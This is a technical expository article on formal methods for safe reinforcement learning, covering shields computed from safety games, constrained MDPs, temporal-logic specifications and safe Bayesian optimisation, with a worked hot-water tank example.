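# Shielding, logically constrained reinforcement learning and constrained Bayesian optimisation: formal methods for safe learning

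## Learning by trial and error under a safety rule

Formal methods for safe learning are techniques for keeping a machine within a precisely stated safety rule while it learns by trial and error. The machine must try things whose effects it does not know, and some of those trials can do damage on a drone, in a chemical plant or in a medical device. Three families of methods address this problem. Shields block unsafe actions while the machine runs. Logically constrained reinforcement learning turns a requirement written in temporal logic into the signal the machine learns from, and its cautious form also limits where the machine may explore. Constrained Bayesian optimisation searches for the best settings, subject to limits, of a system that takes a lot of time or money to test. Its safe variant tests only settings that it can certify as safe from the evidence so far.

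### Reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimisation

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts on an environment in discrete steps. At each step it observes the current state, chooses an action, and receives the next state and a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

The usual model of this situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a set of states with one initial state, a set of actions, a function $P$ that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. One can always meet this condition by enlarging the state to include whatever history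 matters, as Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*. The total reward, or return, is $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone flying over a city grid. The states are the grid cells, the actions are the four compass directions, and a south-west wind makes the outcome uncertain. If the drone flies north from cell 4A, it reaches 4B with probability $p$, and with probability $1-p$ the wind carries it into the building at 5B.

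An agent that does not know these probabilities can still learn to act well. In Q-learning, one of the standard methods, it keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, having received reward $r$ and arrived in state $s'$, it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

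Here $\alpha$ is a step size that controls how far one experience moves the estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate (exploitation) and occasionally takes another to gather information (exploration). Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, note that the estimates converge to the correct values however the agent behaves while collecting data, as long as it tries every state-action pair often enough. To meet this condition, the agent also has to try flying north from 4A.

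Bayesian optimisation deals with a simpler situation, in which no state carries over from one trial to the next. An engineer has a system with adjustable settings, such as the gains of a controller or the temperature of a reactor, and an unknown function relates the settings to performance. Every test is expensive. Murphy describes the aim as finding the function's maximum in as few evaluations as possible, without access to its gradient. After each test, the method updates a probabilistic model of the function, commonly a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every setting. A selection rule uses both to choose the next test. The standard method has no safeguard against choosing a test that damages the system.

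### Why a penalty for harm is not enough

Giving the agent a large negative reward for doing harm does not prevent the first harm, because the penalty has no effect until the agent has received it. Suppose a crash gives a reward of −100 and ends the flight, the Q-learning estimate for flying north from 4A starts at 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The first crash lowers that estimate to −10. In a plain table of estimates, it does not directly change the estimate for the next cell along the same wall. In *Towards Verifiable and Safe Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2019) use the term "soft safety" for the assumption that the agent may enter unsafe states during exploration, whatever follows. They object that most physical systems may break before any meaningful exploration happens. A good simulator or a store of past data removes the danger from training, but only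 if one is already available.

How large the penalty must be depends on the probability of a crash, which the designer rarely knows beforehand. Suppose a short cut between two buildings earns the drone 5 more units of reward per flight than the detour but carries a 1% risk of a crash. With a penalty of 100, the expected loss is 1 unit, so the best policy takes the short cut. The penalty has to exceed 500 for the detour to be the better choice, or 50,000 if the risk is one in ten thousand.

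*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) cites a result that, in the ordinary setting without a bonus for randomness, a large enough penalty yields the same solutions as a strict constraint that keeps the agent where it can remain safe. But that result concerns the optimal policy, which the agent approaches only after exploring. The policy it learns in practice is an approximation, and *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) stresses that such a policy carries no guarantee against violations, especially in situations unlike those in its training.

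According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties such as quadratic ones typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the penalty coefficient goes to infinity, but large coefficients make the learning signal noisier and can make the agent overly cautious. The penalty's shape also matters. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a penalty function that keeps rewarding the agent for moving further into the safe region, so some policies never reach the goal.

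Ending an episode, with some probability, after a violation can give a robot an incentive, at least locally, to violate the constraint. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) analyses a robot that earns a task reward and incurs a running penalty for, say, heavy use of power. The chance of termination scales down both the reward and the penalty, so the robot is penalised less for using power when it breaks a constraint. When termination is certain, the penalty vanishes. The paper proposes replacing all negative rewards with a bounded bonus for good behaviour.

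### Limiting the expected cost

A cleaner approach keeps harm out of the reward and counts it separately. In a constrained MDP each step has a reward and also a cost $c$, and the designer sets a budget $\xi$. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the most common version as

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le \xi,$$

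where $V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ are the expected discounted sums of reward and cost under policy $\pi$. The designer no longer has to guess the weight of the penalty. A standard family of algorithms, the Lagrangian methods, adjusts the weight during training. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a study of heating and ventilation control, the weight rises as long as the mean violation in the latest round of training exceeds a threshold.

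This limits only the average cost. If the budget is an expected cost of 1 per run, a policy meets it exactly when one run in every 100 has a cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of 0. The heating study notes that its multiplier likewise constrains the mean violation, not the violation at each step.

A limit on the average can still bound the probability that a single run is unsafe. Let the cost be 1 for every step in an unsafe state, with no discounting. The probability of ever entering such a state is then at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so if that number is 0.01, at most one run in a hundred enters an unsafe state. The converse does not hold. If a policy enters an unsafe state in one run out of 200 and stays there for ten steps each time, its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05, which breaks a limit of 0.01 even though the probability of entering an unsafe state is below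 1%. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat limits on the probability and limits on the average as distinct problems. They argue that many requirements in robotics, such as a cap on the probability of collision during an episode, are naturally probabilistic.

### Safety, liveness and temporal logic

Costs attached to single steps are awkward for expressing rules about order or duration, such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, has notation for such rules.

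A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Any violation can be detected after a finite stretch of behaviour. For example, once a tank has overflowed, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite stretch of behaviour can violate it, because the good thing may still happen later. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "The drone eventually reaches its target" is a liveness property, but "the drone reaches its target within 30 minutes", an example from Könighofer and colleagues, is a safety property, because it is violated once 30 minutes pass without arrival.

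Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for both kinds. It adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not", and one evaluates a formula from the start of a sequence of observations:

- $\mathsf{G}$, "always": $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{overflow}$ means that the bath never overflows.
- $\mathsf{F}$, "eventually": $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{delivered}$ means that the parcel arrives at some point.
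- $\mathsf{X}$, "next": $\mathit{amber} \to \mathsf{X}\,\mathit{red}$ means that if the traffic light is amber now, it is red at the next step.
- $\mathsf{U}$, "until": $\neg\mathit{driving}\;\mathsf{U}\;\mathit{belted}$ means that the car stays put until the driver has fastened the belt. On the standard reading the driver must also fasten it eventually, so the formula has a liveness part.

To check a formula as events unfold, a program translates it into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads one observation per step and updates its state. Alshiekh and colleagues give an example for a hot-water tank whose inflow valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. With one observation per second, the automaton needs three states for an open valve, three for a closed valve, and an error state. In the state "closed, free to switch", the observation "closed"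 changes nothing, and "open" leads to "open for one second". Two more observations of "open" lead through "open for two seconds" to "open, free to switch". If the valve closes before that, the automaton moves to the error state and never leaves it. Closing the valve works the same way. A sequence of observations breaks the rule exactly when it leads to the error state.

The automaton also records history that the environment state may leave out. A policy that sees only a water level of 50 litres cannot tell how long the valve has been open, so it cannot follow the rule. Pairing each environment state with an automaton state gives a product MDP, in which "50 litres, open for two seconds" is one state and the Markov assumption holds again. An error state does not work for liveness, because there is no specific moment at which a liveness property fails. Hasanbeig and colleagues instead use Büchi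 automata, which accept an infinite run if it visits certain states infinitely often.

### How strong a guarantee is, and when it holds

Two methods can enforce the same rule but give very different guarantees. For a rule that the system must avoid a set of unsafe states, the guarantees have three levels of strength.

| Strength | Condition on the policy | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No possible run enters an unsafe state | Nothing unsafe, if the model is right |
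| With bounded probability | The probability that a run enters an unsafe state is at most $\delta$ | A violation in a share $\delta$ of runs, however severe |
| On average | The expected total cost is at most $\xi$ | Costly runs, if enough others are cheap |

To guarantee that the agent never breaks the safety rule, Könighofer and colleagues remove the probabilities from the MDP and let an adversary choose the wind. Flying north from 4A is then unsafe even if gusts are extremely rare. Wachi and colleagues express their strictest constraints as conditions that hold with probability one. In a finite model, the two requirements are equivalent for a safety property, because a finite sequence of steps that breaks the rule violates both if it has any positive probability. A guarantee this strong may be impossible to obtain. For example, no drone can rule out a collision with aircraft that behave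 highly irregularly. Where the guarantee is possible, the tighter constraint usually lowers the reward.

A probability bound means little without a stated length of time. A 0.1% risk of violation per step gives a 63% chance of at least one violation over 1,000 independent steps.

Safety guarantees differ in when they apply as well as in how strong they are. Some cover only the finished policy, while others cover every action taken during learning too. Alshiekh and colleagues use the stricter sense, defining safe reinforcement learning as learning that satisfies the specification during both learning and execution. Many methods guarantee less. In Wachi and colleagues' table of algorithms, nearly all the methods that learn by live interaction under a limit on expected cost lack a guarantee for the training period, while nearly all those that impose a fixed limit at every step, with probability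 one, have such a guarantee.

More recently, Mestres and colleagues proved that if their method starts from a safe policy, then with high probability every intermediate policy meets its constraint or exceeds it only slightly. How far a policy can exceed it depends on the bias of the estimates and on the number of trial runs behind each update, and the probability that the guarantee fails grows in proportion to the number of updates. They deployed the resulting policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training, though they acknowledge that the implementation does not meet all the theorem's assumptions. Even when those assumptions hold, the constraint applies to each policy and not to each run, so a 1% limit on collisions would still allow each intermediate policy to crash about once in a hundred flights.

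### What each family needs beforehand

An agent that must never enter an undesirable state cannot learn by trial and error which states are undesirable. Alshiekh and colleagues observe that safe exploration in this sense requires outside knowledge. The three families of methods differ in what knowledge they require.

A shield needs a safety property and a model of the environment. The model can be coarse, but it must allow every safety-relevant behaviour that the real environment can show, because the shield gives no protection against dangers the model leaves out. For the water tank, the model only needs to specify that the outflow lies between 0 and 1 litres per second and that the inflow through an open valve lies between 1 and 2. It can omit how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent learns. An algorithm uses the property and the model to compute the winning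 region, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe for ever.

Logically constrained reinforcement learning needs an LTL specification and labelled states. A label lists the basic facts that hold in a state, such as "at the charger" or "near the edge", and the automaton reads these labels. In the method of Hasanbeig and colleagues, the agent only has to observe the label of its current state. It does not need the transition probabilities or a map of all the labels in advance. In a finite MDP, the method aims to find the policy most likely to satisfy the specification, though that probability may still be low in a difficult environment.

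Safe Bayesian optimisation needs a seed set of at least one setting known to be safe, and a bound on how sharply the safety measurement can change between neighbouring settings. The seed set provides a safe first test, and the bound makes it possible to infer from a safe result which nearby settings are also safe. For example, if an engineer knows that the pressure in a reactor rises by at most 0.2 bar per degree, and measures it at 60 degrees as 2 bar below the limit, then every temperature from 60 to 70 degrees is safe to try.

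## How a shield is computed from a safety rule and a model

### Origins in control engineering and hardware design

Control engineers studied components that only block actions long before such components were used with learning agents. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, Ramadge and Wonham (1987) considered systems that change through separate events, such as a factory machine starting a job, finishing it or breaking down. A supervisor watches the events and can disable some of them, such as a machine starting a job, but not others, such as a breakdown. Deciding whether a suitable supervisor exists reduces to finding the largest set of legal event sequences that no uncontrollable event can leave.

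The set has to be the largest because a supervisor that disables everything would often satisfy the specification. The goal is therefore to find the supervisor that restricts the system least, as Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recount in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*. A single least restrictive supervisor exists if every event can be observed, but may not exist if some events are hidden. The theory at first met with indifference and some hostility, including from an anonymous reviewer who wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering".

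*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed shields for hardware designs that are too complex to verify as a whole. One example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may contain logic for sensors, pedestrian buttons and the weather, but the shield enforces only three rules: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without a phase in which both have red. The third rule requires memory, so the shield contains an automaton that tracks which road has green. The shield passes the controller's output through unchanged unless that output breaks a rule. Earlier methods of enforcing rules at run time halted the program or delayed actions until they were known to be safe. A traffic light can do neither, so the shield must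 correct a bad output immediately, without knowing future inputs.

Alshiekh and colleagues replaced the hardware design with a learning agent, which required a model of the environment. The traffic-light rules concern only the controller's inputs and outputs, but whether a tank overflows also depends on how the water responds to the valve.

Supervisory control and the synthesis methods behind shields solve closely related problems, but *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) reports that the two fields had mostly lost their connection and were only just regaining it. Könighofer and colleagues now place shields within supervisory control, the older theory, by treating a shield as a supervisor that disables some of the agent's actions.

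### The abstraction

The shield's model of the environment contains no rewards and no probabilities. It only separates behaviour that the environment might show from behaviour that it cannot show. Alshiekh and colleagues start from an observer function $f: S \to L$, which maps each state of the MDP to a label. For the water tank, the label can be the water level rounded down to a whole litre. A deterministic automaton then reads one label and one action per step. It has a set of states $Q_M$, a transition function $\delta_M$ and a subset $F_M$ of accepted states. The automaton is an abstraction of the MDP if, for every sequence $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \dots$ that the MDP can produce, the run

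$$q_{i+1} = \delta_M\big(q_i, (f(s_i), a_i)\big)$$

stays in $F_M$ for ever.

According to *Lecture 4*, a set of slides on shields from Utrecht University, the abstraction accepts all possible runs, and the safety automaton accepts the safe ones. The abstraction may also accept runs that never happen.

An abstraction that accepts sequences the environment cannot produce is still safe, but it may restrict the agent unnecessarily. An automaton that accepts every sequence is a valid abstraction of any environment, but it is useless because it does not rule out a half-full tank overflowing in the next second with the valve shut.

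The tank holds 100 litres. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litres flow out whether it is open or closed. The abstraction has one state for each whole-litre reading from 0 to 99. With the valve closed, the reading stays the same or falls by 1 each second. With the valve open, the inflow is never smaller than the outflow, so the reading stays the same or rises by 1 or 2.

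The full rule adds to the three-second rule for the valve that the tank must never overflow or run dry:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathsf{G}(\mathit{level} > 0) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}(\mathit{level} < 100)\\
\wedge\;&\mathsf{G}\big((\mathit{open} \wedge \mathsf{X}\,\mathit{close}) \to \mathsf{XX}\,\mathit{close} \wedge \mathsf{XXX}\,\mathit{close}\big)\\
\wedge\;&\mathsf{G}\big((\mathit{close} \wedge \mathsf{X}\,\mathit{open}) \to \mathsf{XX}\,\mathit{open} \wedge \mathsf{XXX}\,\mathit{open}\big)
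\end{aligned}$$

With whole-litre readings, the legal levels are 1 to 99. The safety automaton for the whole rule needs only the six valve states described earlier plus the error state. An illegal reading leads straight to the error state.

### The safety game

The safety automaton and the abstraction read the same pairs of label and action, so a program can run them side by side. A state of the combined machine is a pair $(q, q_M)$, with $q$ from the safety automaton and $q_M$ from the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues treat this machine as the board of a two-player game. In each round the environment supplies a label $l$, the agent answers with an action $a$, and both automata move:

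$$\delta\big((q, q_M), l, a\big) = \big(\delta_s(q, (l,a)),\; \delta_M(q_M, (l,a))\big)$$

Here $\delta_s$ is the transition function of the safety automaton. The agent wins if the game stays for ever in the set

$$F^g = (F \times Q_M) \,\cup\, \big(Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M)\big),$$

where $Q$ contains all the states of the safety automaton and $F$ those in which nobody has yet broken the rule. So a pair is safe if the rule still holds, or if the environment has done something that the abstraction excludes. The exemption for excluded behaviour looks odd, but the construction needs it. Without it, the environment could win the game with an impossible move, such as emptying a full tank in one second, and no shield would ever exist.

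The water-tank game has 602 states. Six valve states combined with 100 readings give 600. The other two are an error state, which merges all the pairs in which the rule is broken, and a "paradise state", which merges all the pairs in which the environment has behaved in a way the abstraction rules out and from which the agent always wins.

To solve the game, an algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states. It starts with $D_0 = G \setminus F^g$, where $G$ is the set of all game states, and repeatedly adds the states from which the environment can force the game into the set:

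$$D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\, g \in G \mid \exists\, l \in L\;\; \forall a \in \mathcal{A}:\; \delta(g, l, a) \in D_i \,\}$$

The set can only grow and $G$ is finite, so eventually a round adds no states. The states in the final set are dangerous, and the rest form the winning region $W$. From any state in $W$, whatever label comes next, the agent has at least one action that keeps it in $W$.

In Könighofer and colleagues' drone game, the agent moves first, so a state is dangerous if the environment can respond to every action with a move into the dangerous set. Cell 4A is dangerous because the wind can cause a crash whether the drone flies north or east. The calculation then adds cells from which the wind can force a crash in two or three steps.

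Once the algorithm has found $W$, the rest is a lookup. In game state $g$, after the label $l$, a pre-shield permits the actions

$$\lambda(g, l) = \{\, a \in \mathcal{A} \mid \delta(g, l, a) \in W \,\}.$$

A post-shield uses the same winning region but outputs a single action. It passes on the agent's choice if that action keeps the system in the region, and otherwise substitutes a fixed action that does.

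*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) describes the result as the maximally permissive winning strategy, which allows every action that belongs to some winning strategy. For a safety property, an agent can mix actions from different winning strategies because each action keeps it in the winning region. This does not work for liveness. A drone that must eventually deliver a parcel can always wait one more minute and still succeed, so the maximally permissive strategy would always allow waiting, even though a drone that keeps waiting never delivers the parcel.

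### The water tank worked through

Each state of the tank game records the reading at the latest command and how long the valve has had its current setting. The next reading shows the effect of that command. The backward calculation finishes after three rounds that add states. The table lists the states that each round adds, except those with an illegal reading.

| Round | Risk of running dry | Risk of overflowing |
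|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valve closed, for any length of time, at 1 litre | Valve open, for any length of time, at 98 or 99 litres |
| 2 | Valve closed for one or two seconds, at 2 litres | Valve open for one or two seconds, at 96 or 97 litres |
| 3 | Valve closed for one second, at 3 litres | Valve open for one second, at 94 or 95 litres |

Round 1 includes the states in which the agent has just kept the valve closed at 1 litre, because the next reading can be 0 and no later action can undo that. Round 2 adds the states in which the valve must stay closed and the level can reach 1 litre before the agent may open it. A tank at 2 litres whose valve is free to switch is not dangerous, because the agent can open the valve as soon as the reading drops to 1. The level then cannot fall, since the inflow is at least 1 litre a second and the outflow at most 1. Only 18 of the 594 states with a legal reading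 are dangerous. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise report that most states of the game are winning.

The shield's two main thresholds follow from round 3. If the agent opens the valve, it must leave the valve open for three seconds. In the worst case, $3 \times 2 = 6$ litres flow in during that time and none flow out. From 93 litres the level can reach $93 + 6 = 99$, which is still legal, and the agent can then close the valve. From 94 it can reach 100, which is illegal, so the shield blocks opening above 93. If the agent closes the valve, up to $3 \times 1 = 3$ litres may drain away before the agent can reopen it. From 4 litres the level can fall to $4 - 3 = 1$, which is legal, but from 3 litres it can fall to 0, which is not, so the shield blocks closing below 4.

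Two further limits apply when the valve is free to switch but the agent proposes to leave it as it is. The valve may stay open only if the tank holds at most 97 litres, because one more second can add 2, and it may stay closed only if the tank holds at least 2 litres, because one more second can remove 1. Between these limits, the shield lets the agent choose. For example, if the valve is closed and free to switch at 50 litres, the agent may open it or keep it closed, and can learn which saves more energy.

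The numbers 93 and 4 follow from the limits on the level, the three-second rule and the bounds on the flow, and they change if any of these changes. If the engineers knew only that the inflow was at most 4 litres a second, three seconds could add 12 litres, and the shield would bar opening the valve above 87. Looking ahead in this way is the main difference between a shield and a simple check on the next state. Alshiekh and colleagues compare it to a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it gets there.

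### Correctness

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of the shield. They write out the proofs for pre-shields and note that the reasoning for post-shields is similar.

Correctness means that every sequence that the environment, the shield and the agent can produce together satisfies the rule, and that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. The proof needs four premises, some of which the paper leaves implicit:

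- The automaton really is an abstraction of the environment, so no real behaviour leaves $F_M$.
- The shield receives the correct label at every step.
- The game starts in the winning region.
- The agent carries out only actions that the shield permits.

Whenever the game is in $W$, the definition of $W$ guarantees an action that keeps it there whatever the label, so the list of permitted actions is not empty. Every action on the list keeps the game in $W$, and the game starts in $W$, so it never leaves. Every state in $W$ also lies in $F^g$, so at each step either the rule holds or the abstraction has rejected the environment's behaviour. The first premise excludes a rejection, so the rule holds at every step.

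The proof does not mention the agent's learning algorithm, its reward or the quality of its current policy. The guarantee therefore covers an agent that acts at random on its first day as well as a fully trained one. It does not mention probabilities either, so it holds however likely the worst case is. (Shields that accept a small risk need a different calculation, with a probabilistic model.)

The shield's guarantee assumes that states are labelled correctly. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep the system out of any state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. A late reading can be as harmful as a wrong one. If the tank's gauge lags by one second while the valve is open, it may read 97 when the true level is 99. The shield would still let the agent leave the valve open, and the tank could overflow.

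### Minimal interference

A shield that blocked almost everything could also be correct. The other theorem shows that this shield blocks an action only when every shield that works for all environments covered by the same abstraction must block it too.

The proof constructs an environment in which the blocked action can lead to a violation. In this environment, every label that the abstraction allows next is equally likely, so any finite sequence of allowed labels has a positive probability. The shield blocks an action only if the environment player could then force a violation using such labels. Because the rule is a safety property, the violation comes after finitely many steps, and the random environment has a positive probability of producing the labels that lead to it, whatever the agent does afterwards. A shield that permitted the action therefore could not guarantee safety in this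 environment. The proof also needs an abstraction without dead ends, meaning that accepted behaviour always has some accepted continuation, which Alshiekh and colleagues assume at the outset.

Suppose the agent closes the tank's valve at 3 litres. In the constructed environment, the reading stays the same or falls by 1 each second, with equal probability. The chance of three falls in a row is $1/8$, which would bring the reading to 0 before the agent may open the valve again. Opening it early would break the three-second rule instead.

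The shield's interference is minimal only relative to the abstraction, which may allow much worse behaviour than the real environment produces. If the inflow in the actual tank never exceeds 1.5 litres a second, three seconds add at most 4.5 litres and opening the valve at 94 is safe, but the shield still forbids it. An agent behind a correct and minimally interfering shield can therefore lose a lot of reward because the model is too conservative, and the only remedy is a tighter model.

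### When the premises fail

Suppose the engineers specified a maximum inflow of 2 litres a second, but a surge in the mains can raise it to 3. The agent opens the valve at 93 litres, as the shield permits, and one second later the reading is 96. The abstraction excludes a rise of 3 litres in one second, so the game moves to the paradise state, where every action counts as winning, and the shield permits all actions for the rest of the run. In this example the valve would have to stay open for two more seconds anyway, and the level could reach 102 litres, which is more than the tank holds.

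The shield thus stops protecting the system when the environment turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Alshiekh and colleagues note that this is evidence that the abstraction is wrong, so an engineer could at least set an alarm to go off when the shield enters the paradise state. But the alarm may come too late. If the surge arrives when the valve is open and the tank holds 97 litres, the overflow will be the first sign that the model is wrong.

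A run can also start outside the winning region. Suppose someone switches the shield on when the tank is at 2 litres and the valve has been closed for one second. Opening the valve breaks the three-second rule, and keeping it closed may drain the tank, so the permitted set is empty from the first step. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls it "hopeless" to ensure safety from such states and restricts its guarantee to runs that start in winning ones. The tank may still not run dry, because the real outflow might be close to zero for the next few seconds. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback for this situation, such as taking a fixed emergency action like braking or landing, or allowing only the safest action available, which is sensible engineering but isn't covered by the theorem.

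There may also be no policy that can satisfy the rule. If the outflow could reach 2 litres a second, the tank might lose 1 litre a second even with the valve open. Starting from 99 litres, the level could fall to 0 in 99 seconds whatever the agent did. The backward calculation would mark every legal level as dangerous, so the winning region would contain no possible starting state. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) excludes this case by limiting its theorem on shields to safety games that have a winning strategy.

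Of the three failures, this one does the least harm, because engineers discover it before the system runs. The real task may still be possible. Perhaps the outflow never exceeds 1 litre a second and the engineers chose 2 to be safe, in which case better measurements would restore the winning region. If the bound is accurate, the engineers could lower the safety requirements where possible, as Könighofer and colleagues suggest, or fit a larger inlet pipe to the tank.

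### Computing cost and the choice of features

The backward calculation that solves the game takes time linear in the size of the game graph, as Könighofer and colleagues note. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield for the water tank in less than a second on a desktop computer, and the one for a robot on a 9-by-9 grid with walls and bombs in 2 seconds.

The difficulty is the size of the graph, which is the product of the safety automaton and the abstraction. The abstraction is in turn a product of everything it tracks. Two tanks with separate valves give $600^2 = 360{,}000$ combinations, and three give 216 million. Supervisory control had the same problem decades earlier. In an example from Wonham and colleagues, a factory cell with 10 machines of 5 states each has $5^{10}$ states, or about 10 million. If the tanks do not affect one another, an engineer can avoid the problem by computing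 a small shield for each. But Wonham and colleagues warn that where machines interact, separately built supervisors can conflict and bring the system to a standstill.

The usual remedy is to leave every feature that does not matter for safety out of the shield's model. Könighofer and colleagues give the temperature and the location of the destination as examples for the delivery drone. The agent still observes these features and learns from them. They report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states after such reductions, though real applications may need far more. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) applies the same reduction to recorded observations before learning a model from them.

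Leaving out information the shield doesn't need can greatly reduce the computation. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a simulated car drives around a block in a 480-by-480-pixel area. The agent receives the car's position and heading, but the shield is told only which sides of the car are less than 60 pixels from a wall. Computing the shield took 2 seconds. The game is also smaller if the rule only restricts the current label, as in "the level is always between 1 and 99", because the safety automaton then needs just one state besides the error state. Without the three-second rule, the tank game would have 102 states instead of 602.

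Leaving out a feature is safe only if the smaller model still includes everything the environment can do. Suppose the outflow of the tank depends on the water temperature, because people draw more water when it is hot. The engineers can drop the temperature from the model as long as the range of 0 to 1 litres a second covers both hot and cold water. The shield then always assumes that the water might be hot, which restricts the agent a little more than necessary. If the engineers had measured the outflow only when the water was cold, the smaller model would exclude the higher outflows that occur when it is hot, and the correctness theorem would no longer apply.

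## Where the shield acts and how it changes learning

Once the winning region is known, engineers can connect the shield to the learning algorithm in two ways. A pre-shield acts before the agent chooses an action, and a post-shield acts afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues call these preemptive and post-posed shielding. Both give the same safety guarantee, but the agent has different experiences under each and so learns differently.

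### One time step with each shield

Suppose the hot-water tank reads 95 litres and the valve is closed and free to switch. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. With a pre-shield, one step runs as follows:

1. The shield reads the label "95 litres" and gives the agent the list of permitted actions, which here contains only "close".
2. The agent chooses an action from the list.
3. The valve stays closed, some water flows out, and the agent receives a new reading and a reward.
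4. The shield updates its own state from the label and the chosen action.

With a post-shield, the agent chooses from all the actions and may propose "open". Opening the valve would leave the winning region, so the shield sends "close" to the valve instead. The new reading and the reward result from closing the valve.

A pre-shield only works with a learning algorithm that accepts a changing list of actions. In Q-learning this takes two small changes. The agent explores only among permitted actions, and the update looks for the best next action only among those the shield will permit:

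$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \lambda(g',\,l')} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\Big]$$

Here $\lambda(g', l')$ is the shield's list for the next step. If a policy assigns probabilities to actions, the program sets the probabilities of blocked actions to zero and rescales the rest. For example, if a drone would fly north, east and south with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the shield blocks north, the other two become 0.6 and 0.4.

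Könighofer and colleagues note that several popular algorithms already have such "masked" versions, but that a pre-shield can be hard to integrate into an algorithm without one. A post-shield is easier to add because it only overwrites unsafe actions. It even works with an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield.

### Which action gets the reward

In the post-shield example, the agent proposed "open", but the reward came from "close". Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent update its estimate for "close" as usual, and they consider two ways of treating "open", which the valve never carried out.

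The agent can record a punishment for the unsafe proposal, which lowers its estimate for opening the valve at 95 litres without the tank overflowing. But it learns this only in states where it has made the unsafe proposal, and it may have visited some states rarely or never. The punishment must also be worse than the reward for the safe action. If the safe action's reward is −0.5, because keeping the valve closed uses 0.5 units of energy, and the punishment is only −0.1, the agent will rate proposing "open" above proposing "close", although both leave the valve closed.

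Alternatively, the agent can credit "open" with the reward that "close" earned. Both proposals have the same effect, so the two estimates approach the same value and the agent has no reason to prefer the safe one. An optimal policy can include unsafe proposals. They are harmless while the shield corrects them, but if someone removes the shield after training, the agent may open the valve at 95 litres.

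Alshiekh and colleagues therefore conclude that the shield must stay on after training in both cases. A pre-shield avoids the question of which action to credit, since the agent always carries out the action it chose. The pre-shield must also stay on, because the agent never tries blocked actions and its estimates for them come from the designer or the neural network rather than from experience.

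Alshiekh and colleagues also propose that the agent submit a ranking of several actions instead of one. The post-shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and chooses one itself only if every ranked action is unsafe. If a drone ranks north, east and south and only north is unsafe, it flies east. The ranking leaves more of the decision to the agent and lets it learn more from one step. If all three actions are unsafe, the agent can update four estimates at once, three for the rejected actions and one for the action executed.

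### Why learning still converges

Q-learning's convergence theorem applies to an MDP, so one has to check that a shielded environment is still an MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues show this by pairing each environment state $s$ with the shield's state $q$. For a post-shield, let $\sigma(b \mid s,q,a)$ be the probability that the shield executes $b$ when the agent proposes $a$. If $a$ is safe, $\sigma$ gives it probability 1. The transition probabilities of the combined system are then

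$$P'\big((s',q') \mid (s,q),a\big) = \sum_{b} \sigma(b \mid s,q,a)\, P(s' \mid s,b)\;\mathbf{1}\big[q' = \delta_S(q, f(s), b)\big],$$

where $\delta_S$ updates the shield's state and the last factor is 1 if the equation in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. These probabilities depend only on the current pair $(s,q)$ and the proposed action, so the combined system is an MDP. With a pre-shield, one keeps the original transition probabilities and deletes the blocked actions. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs then converges here too, under its usual conditions. It finds the best policy available behind the shield, which may earn less than the best policy without one.

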